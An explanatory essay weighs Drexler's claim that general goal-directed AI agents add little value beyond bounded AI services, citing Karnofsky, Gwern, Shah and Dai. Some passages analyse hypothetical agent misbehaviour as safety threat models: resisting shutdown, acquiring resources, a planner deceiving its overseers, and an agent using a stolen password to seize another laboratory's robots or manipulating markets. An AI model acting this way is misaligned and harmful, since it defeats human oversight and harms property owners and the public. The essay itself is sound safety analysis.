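# Whether general goal-directed AI agents add value beyond comprehensive AI services

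## What the claim says and what it was written against

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's technical report from the University of Oxford, proposes a model of advanced artificial intelligence called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of AI systems that do tasks for people and for one another. No single system needs every ability or goals of its own. Drexler concludes that, with such a collection available, a general-purpose AI agent that pursues goals in the world would offer "no compelling value". People in AI safety still dispute this conclusion.

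Suppose a company wants a treatment for a liver disease. It could give the whole job to one AI agent, which reads the literature, picks a protein to target, designs molecules, orders them from a contract laboratory, studies the results, plans the clinical trials and files the applications with the regulator. If the agent lacks a skill, such as predicting whether a compound will damage the heart, it trains itself until it has that skill. The same system pursues the goal throughout and decides each next step.

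The company could instead buy the work in pieces. One AI system searches the literature and returns a ranked list of proteins. The company's scientists choose from the list, and another system proposes molecules. Others estimate toxicity or draft a trial protocol. A coordinating service assigns these subtasks, combines the results and presents them to the people in charge, who approve the trials and decide whether to continue. If no available system can predict heart damage, the company uses a system that builds AI systems. That system gathers data, then trains, tests and delivers a predictor, while the other systems stay unchanged.

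General agents and comprehensive AI services cover the same work. According to Drexler, they differ in whether the ability to develop new skills is hidden inside the agent or located in separate parts of the system that people can inspect.

### Services and agents

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Most of the later discussion relies on this definition. The toxicity system, for example, receives a batch of molecules, uses a limited amount of computing to assess them, returns its estimates and stops.

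These bounds limit the job, not the knowledge used to do it. In Drexler's example, a superb translation system might draw on history, chemistry, psychology and engineering to get a difficult passage right, but its job is still to turn one text into another.

CAIS therefore models general intelligence as a growing set of services that includes the service of developing new services. If services can build new services, the set can extend to whatever task comes up, whereas any fixed list would leave gaps. Shah accordingly treats "comprehensive" as the counterpart of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

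The alternative Drexler argued against is the AGI agent, a single autonomous, self-modifying system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world. The drug-development agent above is an AGI agent because it retrains itself. A system that ran the whole programme with only the abilities it started with would not be an AGI agent, but it would still be a unified agent, which is one system that holds the goal, the plan and the abilities for a whole job, whether or not it modifies itself. The two terms need to be kept separate because several of the best objections to Drexler concern unified agents in general.

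### The superintelligent agent

The view Drexler opposed goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion." The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and parts of Drexler's report respond directly to it. In the version Drexler describes, a particular AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent, gaining great knowledge and power to influence the world along the way.

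The danger comes from combining that power with a goal that has no natural end. An agent built to cure as much liver disease as possible would always have more to do. Being shut down would leave patients uncured, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it. More money, more computers and better algorithms would all help it cure more. Bostrom argues that self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement serve almost any open-ended goal.

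Bostrom also sorted possible superintelligent systems by how much they are allowed to do. In an email exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn summarized the categories as oracles that answer questions, genies that fulfil wishes, and sovereigns that have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Drexler's AGI agent is closest to the sovereign.

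Drexler accepted that such an agent could be catastrophic, but he doubted that the pursuit of useful AI had to produce one. By his account, people believed it did either because self-improving AI might produce agents almost unavoidably or because agents might be so uniquely useful that developers could hardly resist building them. His claim of "no compelling value" answers the argument from usefulness.

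He also thought that the whole picture relied too heavily on the human case. Scott Alexander explains this in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report (2019) by comparing bodies with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Evolution also put many mental skills into one mind with its own drives, but it does not follow that AI must combine them in the same way.

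In 2019, Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, were two different AIs. Now a single language model can translate, write code and plan experiments. Drexler's definition of services still fits such a model, because he defined them by what they do, regardless of how they are implemented. One model could estimate toxicity in one run and draft a trial protocol in another, and each run would count as a service. But the model's range weakens the expectation, present in much of his report, that different services would come from substantially different systems.

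### Karnofsky's tools

Before Drexler, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested an alternative to the superintelligent agent while assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI. His example, which first appears in an email to Tallinn of 15 May 2011, was Google Maps. The program takes a destination, scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It does not drive the car, so the driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

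A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the example into a general distinction between two sets of instructions. Under both, the software first calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work as an agent by speaking its answer or as a tool by listing its top candidates with their scores. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that an AGI in tool mode would be extremely useful and far safer than one in agent mode.

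Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example of the tool version for drug development, though it goes on to argue against relying on tools. An AI learns from chemical structures labeled by whether they turned out to be useful drugs, then classifies new structures. Doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients.

Tallinn worried mainly that little separates the two modes. He asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn the tool into a genie or a sovereign by adding a loop that repeatedly consults its predictions and acts on them. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be, but he argued that someone who owned such a powerful predictor could already get what they wanted from it and would have little reason to let it rewrite itself and act alone. Drexler likewise accepted that people could use his alternative to build the dangerous agent, but questioned what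 they would gain by it.

Services are nonetheless a wider category than tools. They can take actions, and Drexler's examples of what AI systems might do for people include driving a car, caring for a patient and disarming an opponent. They can also be agents, which he called "a class of service-providing products". Karnofsky distinguished displaying an action from executing it, whereas Drexler distinguished work with set limits from a mandate without them. A system that ordered forty compounds, ran the assays on laboratory robots and repeated the failed ones without asking anybody would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Drexler could count it as an ordinary service, as long as the batch, budget and deadline were fixed.

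Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents a little less strictly than the Google Maps example suggests. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay, includes his reply to the worry that a tool would need to act to collect data. He allowed it a predetermined set of safe, simple actions for that purpose, with more freedom as experience showed that particular human checks were unnecessary. Even so, his tools differ enough from Drexler's services that treating them as the same is misleading. Alexander's description of AI services as systems that would just sit around mapping inputs to outputs fits translation but leaves out the services that act.

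### New services on demand

In Drexler's account, automated AI research would produce the heart-damage predictor in the drug programme. As Shah describes it, researchers ordinarily take a problem, define a space of possible solutions, state an objective and run an optimization method until it yields a system that performs the task. Each of these steps is itself a task, and so a candidate for automation. Drexler could already point to work from 2017 in which programs searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to require human insight for some time.

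As more steps become automatic, the client has less to do. Services interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest a design, build and test the system, and then monitor and upgrade it. Some of the systems they build are better tools for AI research, so progress can speed up further progress. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement and distinguishes it from self-improvement because no system in the process has to rewrite itself. For example, the program that built the heart-damage predictor need not change to build it.

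The comprehensive AI services model describes where AI development is heading, but not how to build each service. In the discussion under Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be, when there are so few historical examples to learn from. Shah replied that he could not really explain how. He read the model as extrapolating from the steady growth in the tasks that AI systems can do.

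### Three claims that readers confuse

Drexler wrote the material as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2017) set out the main ideas well before Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, issued the collected text in January 2019. Many of the text's forty main sections overlap, and Drexler apologized in the preface for having made only a modest effort to harmonize their terminology. Someone who reads only parts of it can easily attribute to him a simpler thesis than the one he held, as *How and why to read Drexler on AI* also warns. Readers tend to confuse three statements in particular.

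Drexler holds that AGI agents are unnecessary because, for any task an agent could do, people could obtain a system or a combination of systems to do it without using a fully general agent.

Drexler also makes a stronger claim, that AGI agents add little value. This does not follow from the first claim. Suppose that services could complete the liver programme in eight years and an agent could complete it in four, at half the cost. The agent would be unnecessary but very valuable. The stronger claim is about marginal value, which is what the agent adds for someone who already has the best available combination of services. Drexler variously describes this as "no compelling value", no "unique and substantial value", and relatively low marginal value, none of which means zero value.

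Drexler denies the remaining statement, that nobody will build AGI agents. He thought AGI was likely to arrive "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it, and he noted that advanced services would make it easier to build. Shah's summary obscures this by saying at one point that CAIS "suggests that we will not have AGI agents", although it also discusses what to do if someone makes one. Alexander correctly reported that Drexler assumes somebody will eventually build such an agent, if only for amusement.

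People might build AGI agents even if the agents had little practical value. Drexler named scientific curiosity and long-standing aspiration as motives for building them, and argued that the stronger pressures of military competition, economic competition and human welfare do not in themselves create a need for them. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that people would build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible, and he counted these agents among the especially difficult problems. The existence of such agents would therefore not refute his claim, but it might be refuted if they did useful work that services could not match at a similar cost.

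## Drexler's argument and what a counterexample must show

Drexler makes his case for "no compelling value" in sections 11 to 13 of his report. He does not set it out step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People value AI systems for the services they deliver.
2. No single service needs every competence that AI systems can have.
3. Meeting new demands takes a general ability to develop new services.
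4. A set of services can provide that ability.
5. Therefore a unified agent adds nothing that was not already available.

Drexler draws his conclusion only about AGI agents, which modify themselves, but his premises count equally against a unified agent with fixed abilities. This wider conclusion is most worth testing because many people now use agents that carry out long jobs without retraining themselves.

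### Which premises are empirical

The premise that people value AI for its services is nearly true by definition, because Drexler uses "service" for anything a system does for a client, from proving a theorem to writing a symphony. His list of what clients care about is more useful here: the scope, quality and reliability of the services, and the time, money and human effort needed to get them. Any comparison between services and agents has to use these measures.

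Shah's definition also requires a service to deliver a bounded result. A system that goes on making money for as long as it can would be a service in Drexler's loose sense but not in Shah's. Someone who wants such a system would have to buy a series of bounded services instead, perhaps a month of trading at a time. The premise does not settle whether the series would be worth as much to them as one open-ended mandate, which is an empirical question.

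Drexler thinks we can "safely assume" that no single service needs every competence. This empirical claim is surely true as worded, since a system that drafts trial protocols has no use for celestial mechanics. But his argument needs the stronger claim that the competences a job does need can be divided among separate systems without much loss. Drexler defended this in emails that Shah posted under his summary. He expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, particle physics and ancient Greek, and he thought this reflected the structure of the tasks, regardless of the limits of human minds. Shah suspected instead that people split large problems into parts because they lack the brain size and data to do anything else, but he admitted that he did not know how to argue the point further.

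A commenter called lemonhope proposed testing this by training two neural networks on different tasks, one on a Mario game and one on translating Greek, then connecting their internal layers and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Language models have since learned Greek and chemistry in a single network, which is some evidence for Shah's position as it applies to training. But when a trained model estimates heart damage, it still uses very little of what it learned about Greek.

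Hardly anyone disputes the premise that new demands call for a general ability to develop new services. Its only empirical claim is that people will keep wanting things done that no existing system does. An AGI agent would need the same ability, so the premise favors neither side.

The argument depends most on the claim that a set of services can provide that ability, and section 11 mainly defends this claim. In the usual story of runaway AI, a system first becomes good at building AI and only later at planning to seize control. Drexler adds that this system will have weaker predecessors, which developers will already know how to train and apply. Once one of these predecessors can build other systems with little human help, developers can use it for whatever they need next. Sealing it inside a self-improving agent is one of many options, and would be compelling only if the alternatives were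 worse.

In the liver programme, the agent that trains itself to predict heart damage must contain something that gathers data, chooses a design, trains a predictor and tests it. If the company can call that part directly, it has a development service and no longer needs the rest of the agent. Drexler applies the same reasoning to future discoveries. If a breakthrough would let an agent improve itself, developers could also use it outside the agent.

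This reasoning depends on two empirical assumptions. The first is that AI can do the development work, which Drexler could only extrapolate in 2019. The second is that AI can still do it as a separate service, outside the agent. For example, an agent that has worked on liver disease for two years may have learned that one of the assays misreads a certain family of compounds. A development service has only the information in the request, so a person or another service has to recognize that the assay matters and pass the information on. The agent would have saved that effort.

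Drexler believes that events have supported his argument. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of coordinating them, has become central. For the first point, he cites a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which found that state-of-the-art results increasingly came from compound systems. The post is good evidence that developers can divide work among components, but it is almost three years old and lacks the comparison that matters here, between compound systems and one unified agent on the same tasks.

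### From available to valuable

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that unified agents are unnecessary. To support the stronger claim about value, Drexler must also show that services match such agents on his list of criteria, which are quality, reliability, time, cost and human effort. He adds this premise in section 13, where he argues that CAIS gives up neither efficiency nor generality.

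His main reason is that AGI agents look simpler than they are, because people picture one system that fluidly does everything and compare it with an awkward collection of parts. An agent that can run the liver programme must still contain something equivalent to a toxicity predictor, a protocol writer and a way of combining their results. Building these into one system hides the complexity without removing it, and Drexler found the rewards for merging them "difficult to see".

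In the emails, Drexler extended the argument to integration, saying that whatever mechanisms join the abilities inside an agent should work about as well between services. Services could exchange the numerical representations that neural networks use internally instead of written reports, and developers could train two services together if they often shared a job. Shah replied that services joined this tightly would become as hard to inspect as the agent. People could no longer be sure what information a given service lacked, or notice when one began to misbehave.

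I find Shah's reply persuasive, but it bears more on safety than on value.

Services that merge until they perform like an agent still count as services, and a client who cares only about results loses nothing. But merging removes the inspection and separate testing that Drexler offers as reasons to prefer services.

Language models have weakened another part of section 13. Drexler thought AGI agents would be harder to build than services because broad abilities would have to be combined in a single system, but one training run can now do much of that. This makes it easier to build both a unified agent and services that share the model, so it does not show which arrangement does better work. Unification may be more efficient in some ways, and critics have doubted that anyone can divide up the coordination of services, but these are questions about particular kinds of work.

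### When "comprehensive" means "general"

In section 13.3, Drexler says he intends the match between "comprehensive" and "general", which Shah's summary also draws, to hold by definition. Anyone who proposes that an AGI agent could provide a service beyond the scope of CAIS has therefore either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as infeasible or incoherent.

Suppose a critic claims that services would never notice that a strange result in the toxicity data and a delay at the contract laboratory have the same cause. Drexler can answer that noticing this connection is a task, so a service can do it. If no such service exists, the development services will build one. If they fail, the set of services is not yet comprehensive. He can give the same answers for any other task, including acting like a single agent, because fully developed CAIS includes a service that coordinates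 all the others behind one seamless interface.

The definition answers the objection that services are narrow while the world's problems are broad, because that objection overlooks the role of development services. But the definition cannot show that comprehensive services are possible or good. If a library holds every book by definition, nobody can name a book it lacks. People can still ask whether anyone could build the library, how much it would cost and how long they would wait for a book.

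Wei Dai raised an objection of this kind when he asked about forecasting the effects of new technologies, a question Shah could not answer in detail. Dai argued that a forecasting service built from narrow methods would probably miss the consequences that were new. A general-purpose reasoner might catch them, but it could also replace many of the separate services, and by then the world would have moved past CAIS. Drexler could call the reasoner a service if it answered one question on a fixed budget. That would be true by definition, but it would not refute Dai's expectation that one general system would take over the work of many.

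Shah expects a structured set of services to be the first system able to do most complex tasks. As computing power, data and model size grow, he expects integrated systems to overtake it on those tasks, while structured services move on to harder ones. If he is right, a task that at first supports Drexler's argument could become evidence against it within a few years.

### The proof from the other side

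Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contains a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, and an agent that does this is a tool. So every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the set open to an agent, and V(s) measures how well strategy s does the job, then T is contained in A, and

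max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T.

Where acting does not help, the agent does as well as the tool. Where it does help, the agent can do better.

Gwern requires that the agent have enough data to learn when it should stop acting and that it look far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. These conditions matter because the inequality compares the best strategies in each set, but training does not always find the best one, and a larger set takes more searching. Gwern accepts that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train, though he expects them to perform better in the end. He also notes that someone could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, since the inequality allows for a tie.

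The proof is also weak against Drexler because it concerns tools, which cannot act, while many of his services can. AlphaGo, one of Gwern's examples, first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, so action clearly helped. But the self-play was practice at one game, in training that came to an end. It fits the description of a bounded agent service, which plans and acts within a set task, time limit and budget. The example shows that acting is useful, but not whether it is useful to have a goal that outlasts the job.

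The proof is easy to repair if the unified agent can hire services. It can then do whatever they can do, so the best agent is at least as good as the best combination of services. Drexler's definition implies the reverse, that the best combination of services is at least as good as the best agent, because a comprehensive set of services can include one that does exactly what the agent does.

Let U be the value of the best work a unified agent can do, and S the value of the best work services can do, with c(U) and c(S) for what each costs in money, time and human effort. The marginal value of the agent is

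M = (U − c(U)) − (S − c(S)).

The repaired proof gives U ≥ S, and Drexler's definition gives S ≥ U. If both hold, U equals S, and M reduces to the difference in cost, c(S) − c(U). Neither definition gives any information about that difference, so arguments about what is possible cannot settle the dispute about marginal value. Because budgets are limited, a difference in cost will often appear as a difference in quality, with one arrangement getting less done for the same money.

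### Dai and Shah on building an agent from services

In section 32 of his report, Drexler argues that dangerous superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability, because people will have powerful services before anyone has AGI agents and can use the interval to prepare defenses unopposed. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Dai asked why there would be such an interval, and why nobody would assemble an AGI agent from services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could.

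Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that services could do any task the agent could, although Shah himself thought unified agents seemed to work better. Dai suggested a motive this answer overlooks, which is that someone who built an agent quickly might be able to take over the world before the defenses were ready. Shah guessed that Drexler would disagree, arguing that the agent would not be much more capable than everyone else's services.

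Dai asked why, in that case, Drexler discusses defenses against AGI agents at such length. Governments would already need police and armies that could deal with people using powerful services for hostile ends, and the same forces should be able to deal with an agent no more capable than those people.

Drexler's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. An agent could be no better than services at useful work and still be more dangerous, because it might resist being shut down and would have no owner to threaten with punishment. This danger gives some reason for special defenses but does not explain why there would be time to prepare them.

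Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected AGI agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services would not. Drexler says so twice in section 12, but Dai could not see why it should be true. A person could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet.

Shah answered that existing methods produced systems that optimize over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to train one to plan over the very long term. He imagined a planner that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and an executor that performs the plan's next step. Both are bounded, and he argued that together they could take on any long task without any tendency to preserve themselves or gather resources. Dai replied that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer might still return a plan that involved deceiving the people who could stop it. Shah conceded this, but he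 thought the dangerous subgoals would be easier to deal with because they would now belong to the plan, which people could read. Dai had already pointed out that someone in a hurry might remove whatever made the plans readable.

Shah also thought that Drexler would not call this pair an AGI agent, because the whole system had not been trained to pursue a long-term goal. Both men considered this an important crux. Dai thought that Drexler had not argued his side convincingly, and Shah agreed that the arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

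Dai's objection weakens Drexler's claim about timing more than his claim about value. If anyone can make an agent by connecting a planner to an executor, then services already do nearly everything the agent does, and the agent adds little value, as Drexler says. But the agent would take almost no extra work to build, so people would build it even if the advantage were small or went only to them.

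Drexler has said little about when people might want agents. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, although sympathetic to him, lists this among the topics he mostly does not address, and a commenter who took part in the 2019 discussion recalls that he ignored such questions when others raised them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that no endeavor, grand or narrow, requires "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives". His evidence is that human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon while dividing up planning, decisions and execution. This is a strong example of how much a divided organization can do, but no unified agent capable of running a Moon programme existed, so nobody knows whether one would have done it sooner or for less money.

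### Three conditions

A counterexample has to supply the comparison that the Moon programme cannot. It must show that:

1. a unified agent does the job;
2. the best combination of services does it materially worse at equal cost; and
3. the gap comes from the agent's unity or its lasting goals, not from a stronger underlying model.

The agent in a counterexample must actually do the job. Otherwise a critic could compare an imaginary agent that never loses track of anything with real services and all their faults. Drexler's defenders must follow the same rule. If an agent can run a drug programme this year, they cannot answer with services that someone may develop ten years from now.

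A counterexample must compare the agent with the best available combination of services. If a company gets better results from an agent than from one clumsy pipeline, that mainly shows that the pipeline was bad. A fair combination could include a good coordinating service, a shared record of the project, independent checkers, and bounded agent services for parts of the work, but not a single system that does the whole job. Otherwise, Drexler could count the unified agent as one of his own services, and no counterexample could succeed.

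A counterexample must compare the agent with services that use the same amount of money, computing power, time and human effort. An agent that produces a better trial design with ten times as much computing power is not yet a counterexample. Human effort includes the hours people spend writing instructions for services and checking the results, as well as the hours they spend supervising the agent.

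Drexler grants that agents may have some marginal value, so a slight advantage would not refute him. He claims that there is no compelling reason to take on the greater difficulty and risk of building self-modifying agents. An advantage is therefore material if a well-informed client would accept the added difficulty and risk to get it. No single percentage can define "materially", because the threshold depends on the agent. A smaller advantage would be enough for an agent that does not modify itself and stops when the job is done, since it adds less risk.

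The condition about the underlying model is the easiest to overlook. If an agent built on a new model beats a set of services built on last year's, the most likely explanation is that the new model is better. A fair test would give both sides the same model, tools, data and budget. One side would assign the whole liver programme to a single system, and the other would divide it among separate runs with defined inputs and outputs. If the single system won, the testers could give the services a fuller shared record and try again. If that closed the gap, the services had lacked information, which is a fault in their setup.

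A remaining gap would show that unity helps. It would count against Drexler's expectation that people can divide broad jobs without much loss, but the better system might still have a deadline, a budget and a stopping point. Testing lasting goals requires comparing a system that pursues its goal indefinitely with one that gets the same work as a series of bounded jobs, with its records carried over from each job to the next. If the system with the lasting goal did materially better, Drexler could not claim that advantage for services by relabeling the system as one, because the advantage would come from the lasting goal, which his services lack.

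## How to tell a bounded agent service from an open-ended agent

Drexler's claim is easier or harder to defend depending on which agents count as services. No counterexample can succeed if every agent counts. If none does, Drexler has to show that systems that never plan or act by themselves can match systems that do both, a position few people would try to defend now that companies give agents long programming jobs. Anyone testing the claim should therefore decide which systems count as services before comparing their performance, because afterwards it is too tempting to classify the winner in whichever way suits the argument.

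### Drexler's agents

Section 12 of Drexler's report includes "stable agent services" among the things comprehensive AI services should provide. In section 13.5, he accepts that artificial, intelligent, general agents would surely be useful, but places them within the scope of his model. Broad abilities therefore don't disqualify an agent from being a bounded service. The criteria are that it is "stable", meaning that it does not keep rewriting itself, and "task-focused".

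Section 7 applies this position to agents that seem poor candidates for services. By 2018, researchers were building agents with a kind of curiosity that led them to seek new experiences, because a reward at the end of a long series of actions taught them too little. These agents practised on loosely defined tasks in human-like surroundings. Drexler answers that skills and goals are separate. Humans acquire life goals along with their skills, but a system can learn any number of bounded tasks without acquiring a goal that outlasts them. A laboratory robot that learned to handle glassware through months of free play could still run one batch of assays and stop.

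He did not think such training was harmless. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers aimed, among other things, to make its conversations as long as possible. It is hard to say whether this task is bounded, because every conversation ends but none is long enough to satisfy the objective.

Drexler acknowledges in section 12 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and in section 14 he says the same of agents and non-agents. He offers both remarks as reasons for more safety research, but they also matter for his claim about value. If services shade gradually into AGI agents, two people could look at the same successful system and disagree about whether it shows that services are enough. Some cases are still clear, since a program that translates a sentence is a bounded service and one that makes as much money as it can is an open-ended agent.

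### Is "service" too vague?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, worried that people had replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI with an equally fuzzy notion of a service. He thought the word made sense for present systems but might not for much more powerful ones.

Wei Dai objected more strongly that "service" covered everything from simple image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and that the more advanced services were hard to tell apart from AGI. He thought "AGI" was fairly precise because it meant something close to an expected utility maximizer, a system that assigns a value to each possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

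Shah agreed that this was roughly what Drexler meant by an AGI agent, but he doubted that the definition was precise. Taken literally, it excludes nothing, because any behavior maximizes some measure of value. A stone lying in a field, for example, maximizes lying still. Shah suspected that people had long-term goals in mind, but he did not know how to define those exactly. He concluded that "AGI agent" was only slightly clearer than "service".

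Dai then said he meant a system whose internal reasoning resembles utility maximization, but he saw that this would include systems that look only a short way ahead. He next proposed a system that uses a wide range of abilities to steer the future according to its preferences. Shah replied that one could describe even a pocket calculator as having preferences, but it would be useless to do so. He thought the idea of preferences also fitted systems trained by reinforcement learning badly, because they carried out learned behavior that they could not easily revise when circumstances changed. That was a fair description in 2019, but current agents revise their plans when a step fails.

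Dai was right that "service" is the vaguer word. An image classifier and a strategic planner can both be called services, though they share little beyond having a client. But his own definition depends on how a system reasons internally, which a client usually cannot see. Another reply in the same discussion suggests avoiding this problem by focusing more on a system's properties than on what people call it.

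### Six questions to ask about a system

Most of the relevant properties are visible from outside, at least in part. A reader can ask of any system:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. What ends the task?
3. What budget and permissions does the system have?
4. What does it remember between tasks?
5. Does it change itself?
6. Does it start work unasked?

A person can specify a goal in full, as when a chemist asks for toxicity estimates on forty named compounds, or give a broad aim, such as keeping the liver programme on schedule, and let the system choose smaller goals that serve it. The broader the aim, the more the system decides what to pursue.

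A task can be open-ended even if its subject is narrow. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a system whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. "Best possible" sets no point at which the system has enough machinery, whereas the task of translating a sentence is finished once the sentence is translated.

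Budgets limit how much money, computing power and time a system can use, while permissions limit what it can reach. A client needs to know both, because an agent with ten dollars and the password to the company's laboratory can do more damage than one with ten thousand dollars and no password.

Digital systems can work without forming long-term memories. Drexler compares them with a human expert who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories and can still solve hard problems. Developers can get the same effect by returning a system to a saved state after each job. A system that does remember can still finish its jobs if what it keeps only helps with the next one, such as a note that one assay misreads a certain family of compounds. If it keeps a list of aims it has not yet achieved, its last job has not really ended.

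A system can improve without changing itself. Self-driving cars, as Drexler describes them, collect experience on the road, but the manufacturer pools it from the whole fleet, trains new software centrally and can test it before release. The liver agent that trains itself to predict heart damage, by contrast, does both the task and its own development. Some agents fall between these cases because they leave their underlying model alone but write themselves new instructions or tools. Drexler's word "stable" does not specify how much of this an agent can do and still count as stable.

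A bounded service can start work without being asked, as a smoke alarm does, so this doesn't distinguish it from an open-ended agent. A service that checks a laboratory's instruments whenever their readings drift is following a standing instruction, and each check can still be short and use few resources.

These answers are not equally important. What ends the task and what resources the system may use determine whether it is a service at all, at least by Shah's definition, which closely follows the conclusions of Drexler's overview. Whether the system changes itself helps determine whether it is an AGI agent. The source of its goals, its memory and its readiness to start work indicate how easily a series of bounded tasks could turn into one that never ends.

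### A limit on value or a limit on time

"Bounded" has at least two meanings, and Ngo and Shah found that they were using different ones. Shah had argued that a service could be a rational maximizer as long as the function it maximized was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it could seize many more resources to fulfil that function. Leaving them alone would be irrational by the service's own measure, but taking them would be unsafe, and the service would then hardly be using bounded resources.

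Shah accepted that it would take them. But he had meant a limit on time, not on the total value the system could achieve, and he hoped that no system could seize a great deal and use it before its time ran out.

Suppose a system must supply a laboratory with forty pure compounds. It scores 1 if all forty are pure and 0 otherwise, so the score is capped at 1. After one round of tests, a 1 percent chance remains that at least one compound is impure, and each further round cuts that chance to a tenth of its previous value. The expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999 but never reaches 1, so another round always helps a little. If the score ignores cost, the system has a reason to keep buying instruments for as long as it exists, so capping the score does not limit its spending.

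Now give a system five days and one point for every compound it tests in that time, with no cap. It can test eight a day, for a total of 40. It could also take over a second laboratory and test sixteen a day, but gaining control would take ten days, during which it could test nothing. The five days would be over first, so it leaves the second laboratory alone. With a limit of T days, the system scores 8T if it keeps to its own laboratory and 16(T − 10) if it takes over the other. The takeover pays only when

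16(T − 10) > 8T, or T > 20.

A five-day limit therefore gives a wide margin of safety, and the system needs no scruples about other people's property.

The margin depends on how long a takeover takes. If it takes d days instead of ten, it lets the system test more compounds whenever T is greater than 2d. Suppose the system finds a password that gives it control of the second laboratory's robots within a day. It can then test sixteen compounds on each of the remaining four days, for a total of 64 instead of 40, so the five-day limit no longer removes the reason for a takeover. Software can copy files, rent computers and use stolen passwords in minutes, so d is small for many of the resources an AI system might want. Shah's answer works best for resources that are slow to acquire, such as factories and laboratories, and worst for those that can be acquired just by logging in.

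A time limit also does not prevent harm that pays off quickly. Drexler gives the example of a reinforcement learning system with full internet access that must bring as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A one-month limit on trading would leave it plenty of time to do this.

A time limit also gives a system no reason to account for what happens afterwards. If the testing system can finish two more compounds on Friday by running the robots until they break, it loses nothing when the staff find them broken on Monday.

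Shah's limit also has to be part of the system's goal. A company that switches off its agent on Friday evening limits how long the agent runs, but the agent's goal may still depend on what happens on Saturday, which would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. A system that gives no weight to anything after Friday has no such reason. An observer may not be able to tell the two systems apart during the week.

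In section 8, Drexler asks for objectives that are limited in space and scope as well as time, and that charge the system for the resources it uses and for its unintended effects on people. Such charges would change both laboratory examples. If the objective deducted 0.001 points for each extra round of purity tests, the system would run one more, which gains 0.009, and skip the next, which gains only 0.0009. If the objective deducted more than 24 points for using the second laboratory's robots, the system with the password would score higher without them. A deadline is useful but not sufficient without such deductions, and somebody has to think of the robots and set the deduction in advance, or build a system that can. Drexler hopes that models trained to predict human approval and disapproval could supply many of these deductions.

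### A coding agent with one task

Suppose a programmer at the drug company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a dose calculator round down. The agent is a bounded agent service on any reading of the term. The programmer set its goal, and the job ends when the calculator rounds correctly and its existing tests still pass. The agent has an hour and can edit only the calculator's code. It remembers nothing from earlier jobs, does not alter itself, and started only when asked.

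If the programmer asks the same agent to make the calculator as fast as possible, no particular speed completes the task. Only the assignment has changed, so the questions apply to a system together with its instructions, not to the product alone.

Real requests are rarely as clear-cut as the rounding bug. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a general agent that used its own computer to do tasks for people. In the sample requests, users could ask it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or to analyze three competitors and make a slide deck. The agent asked permission before consequential actions, and users could stop it at any time. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users started every task, though she wanted later agents to do things without being asked.

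Most of these answers point to a bounded service. The budget is less clear, since neither the breakfast nor the slide deck came with a deadline or a spending limit. It is also unclear who decides that the work is finished. OpenAI wrote that an earlier computer-using agent clicked, scrolled and typed until "it decides that the task is completed" or until it needed the user. Such an agent has a stopping point, but the user depends on the agent to recognize it. Programmers can check the work more easily than people buying breakfast, because they can run tests that the agent did not write.

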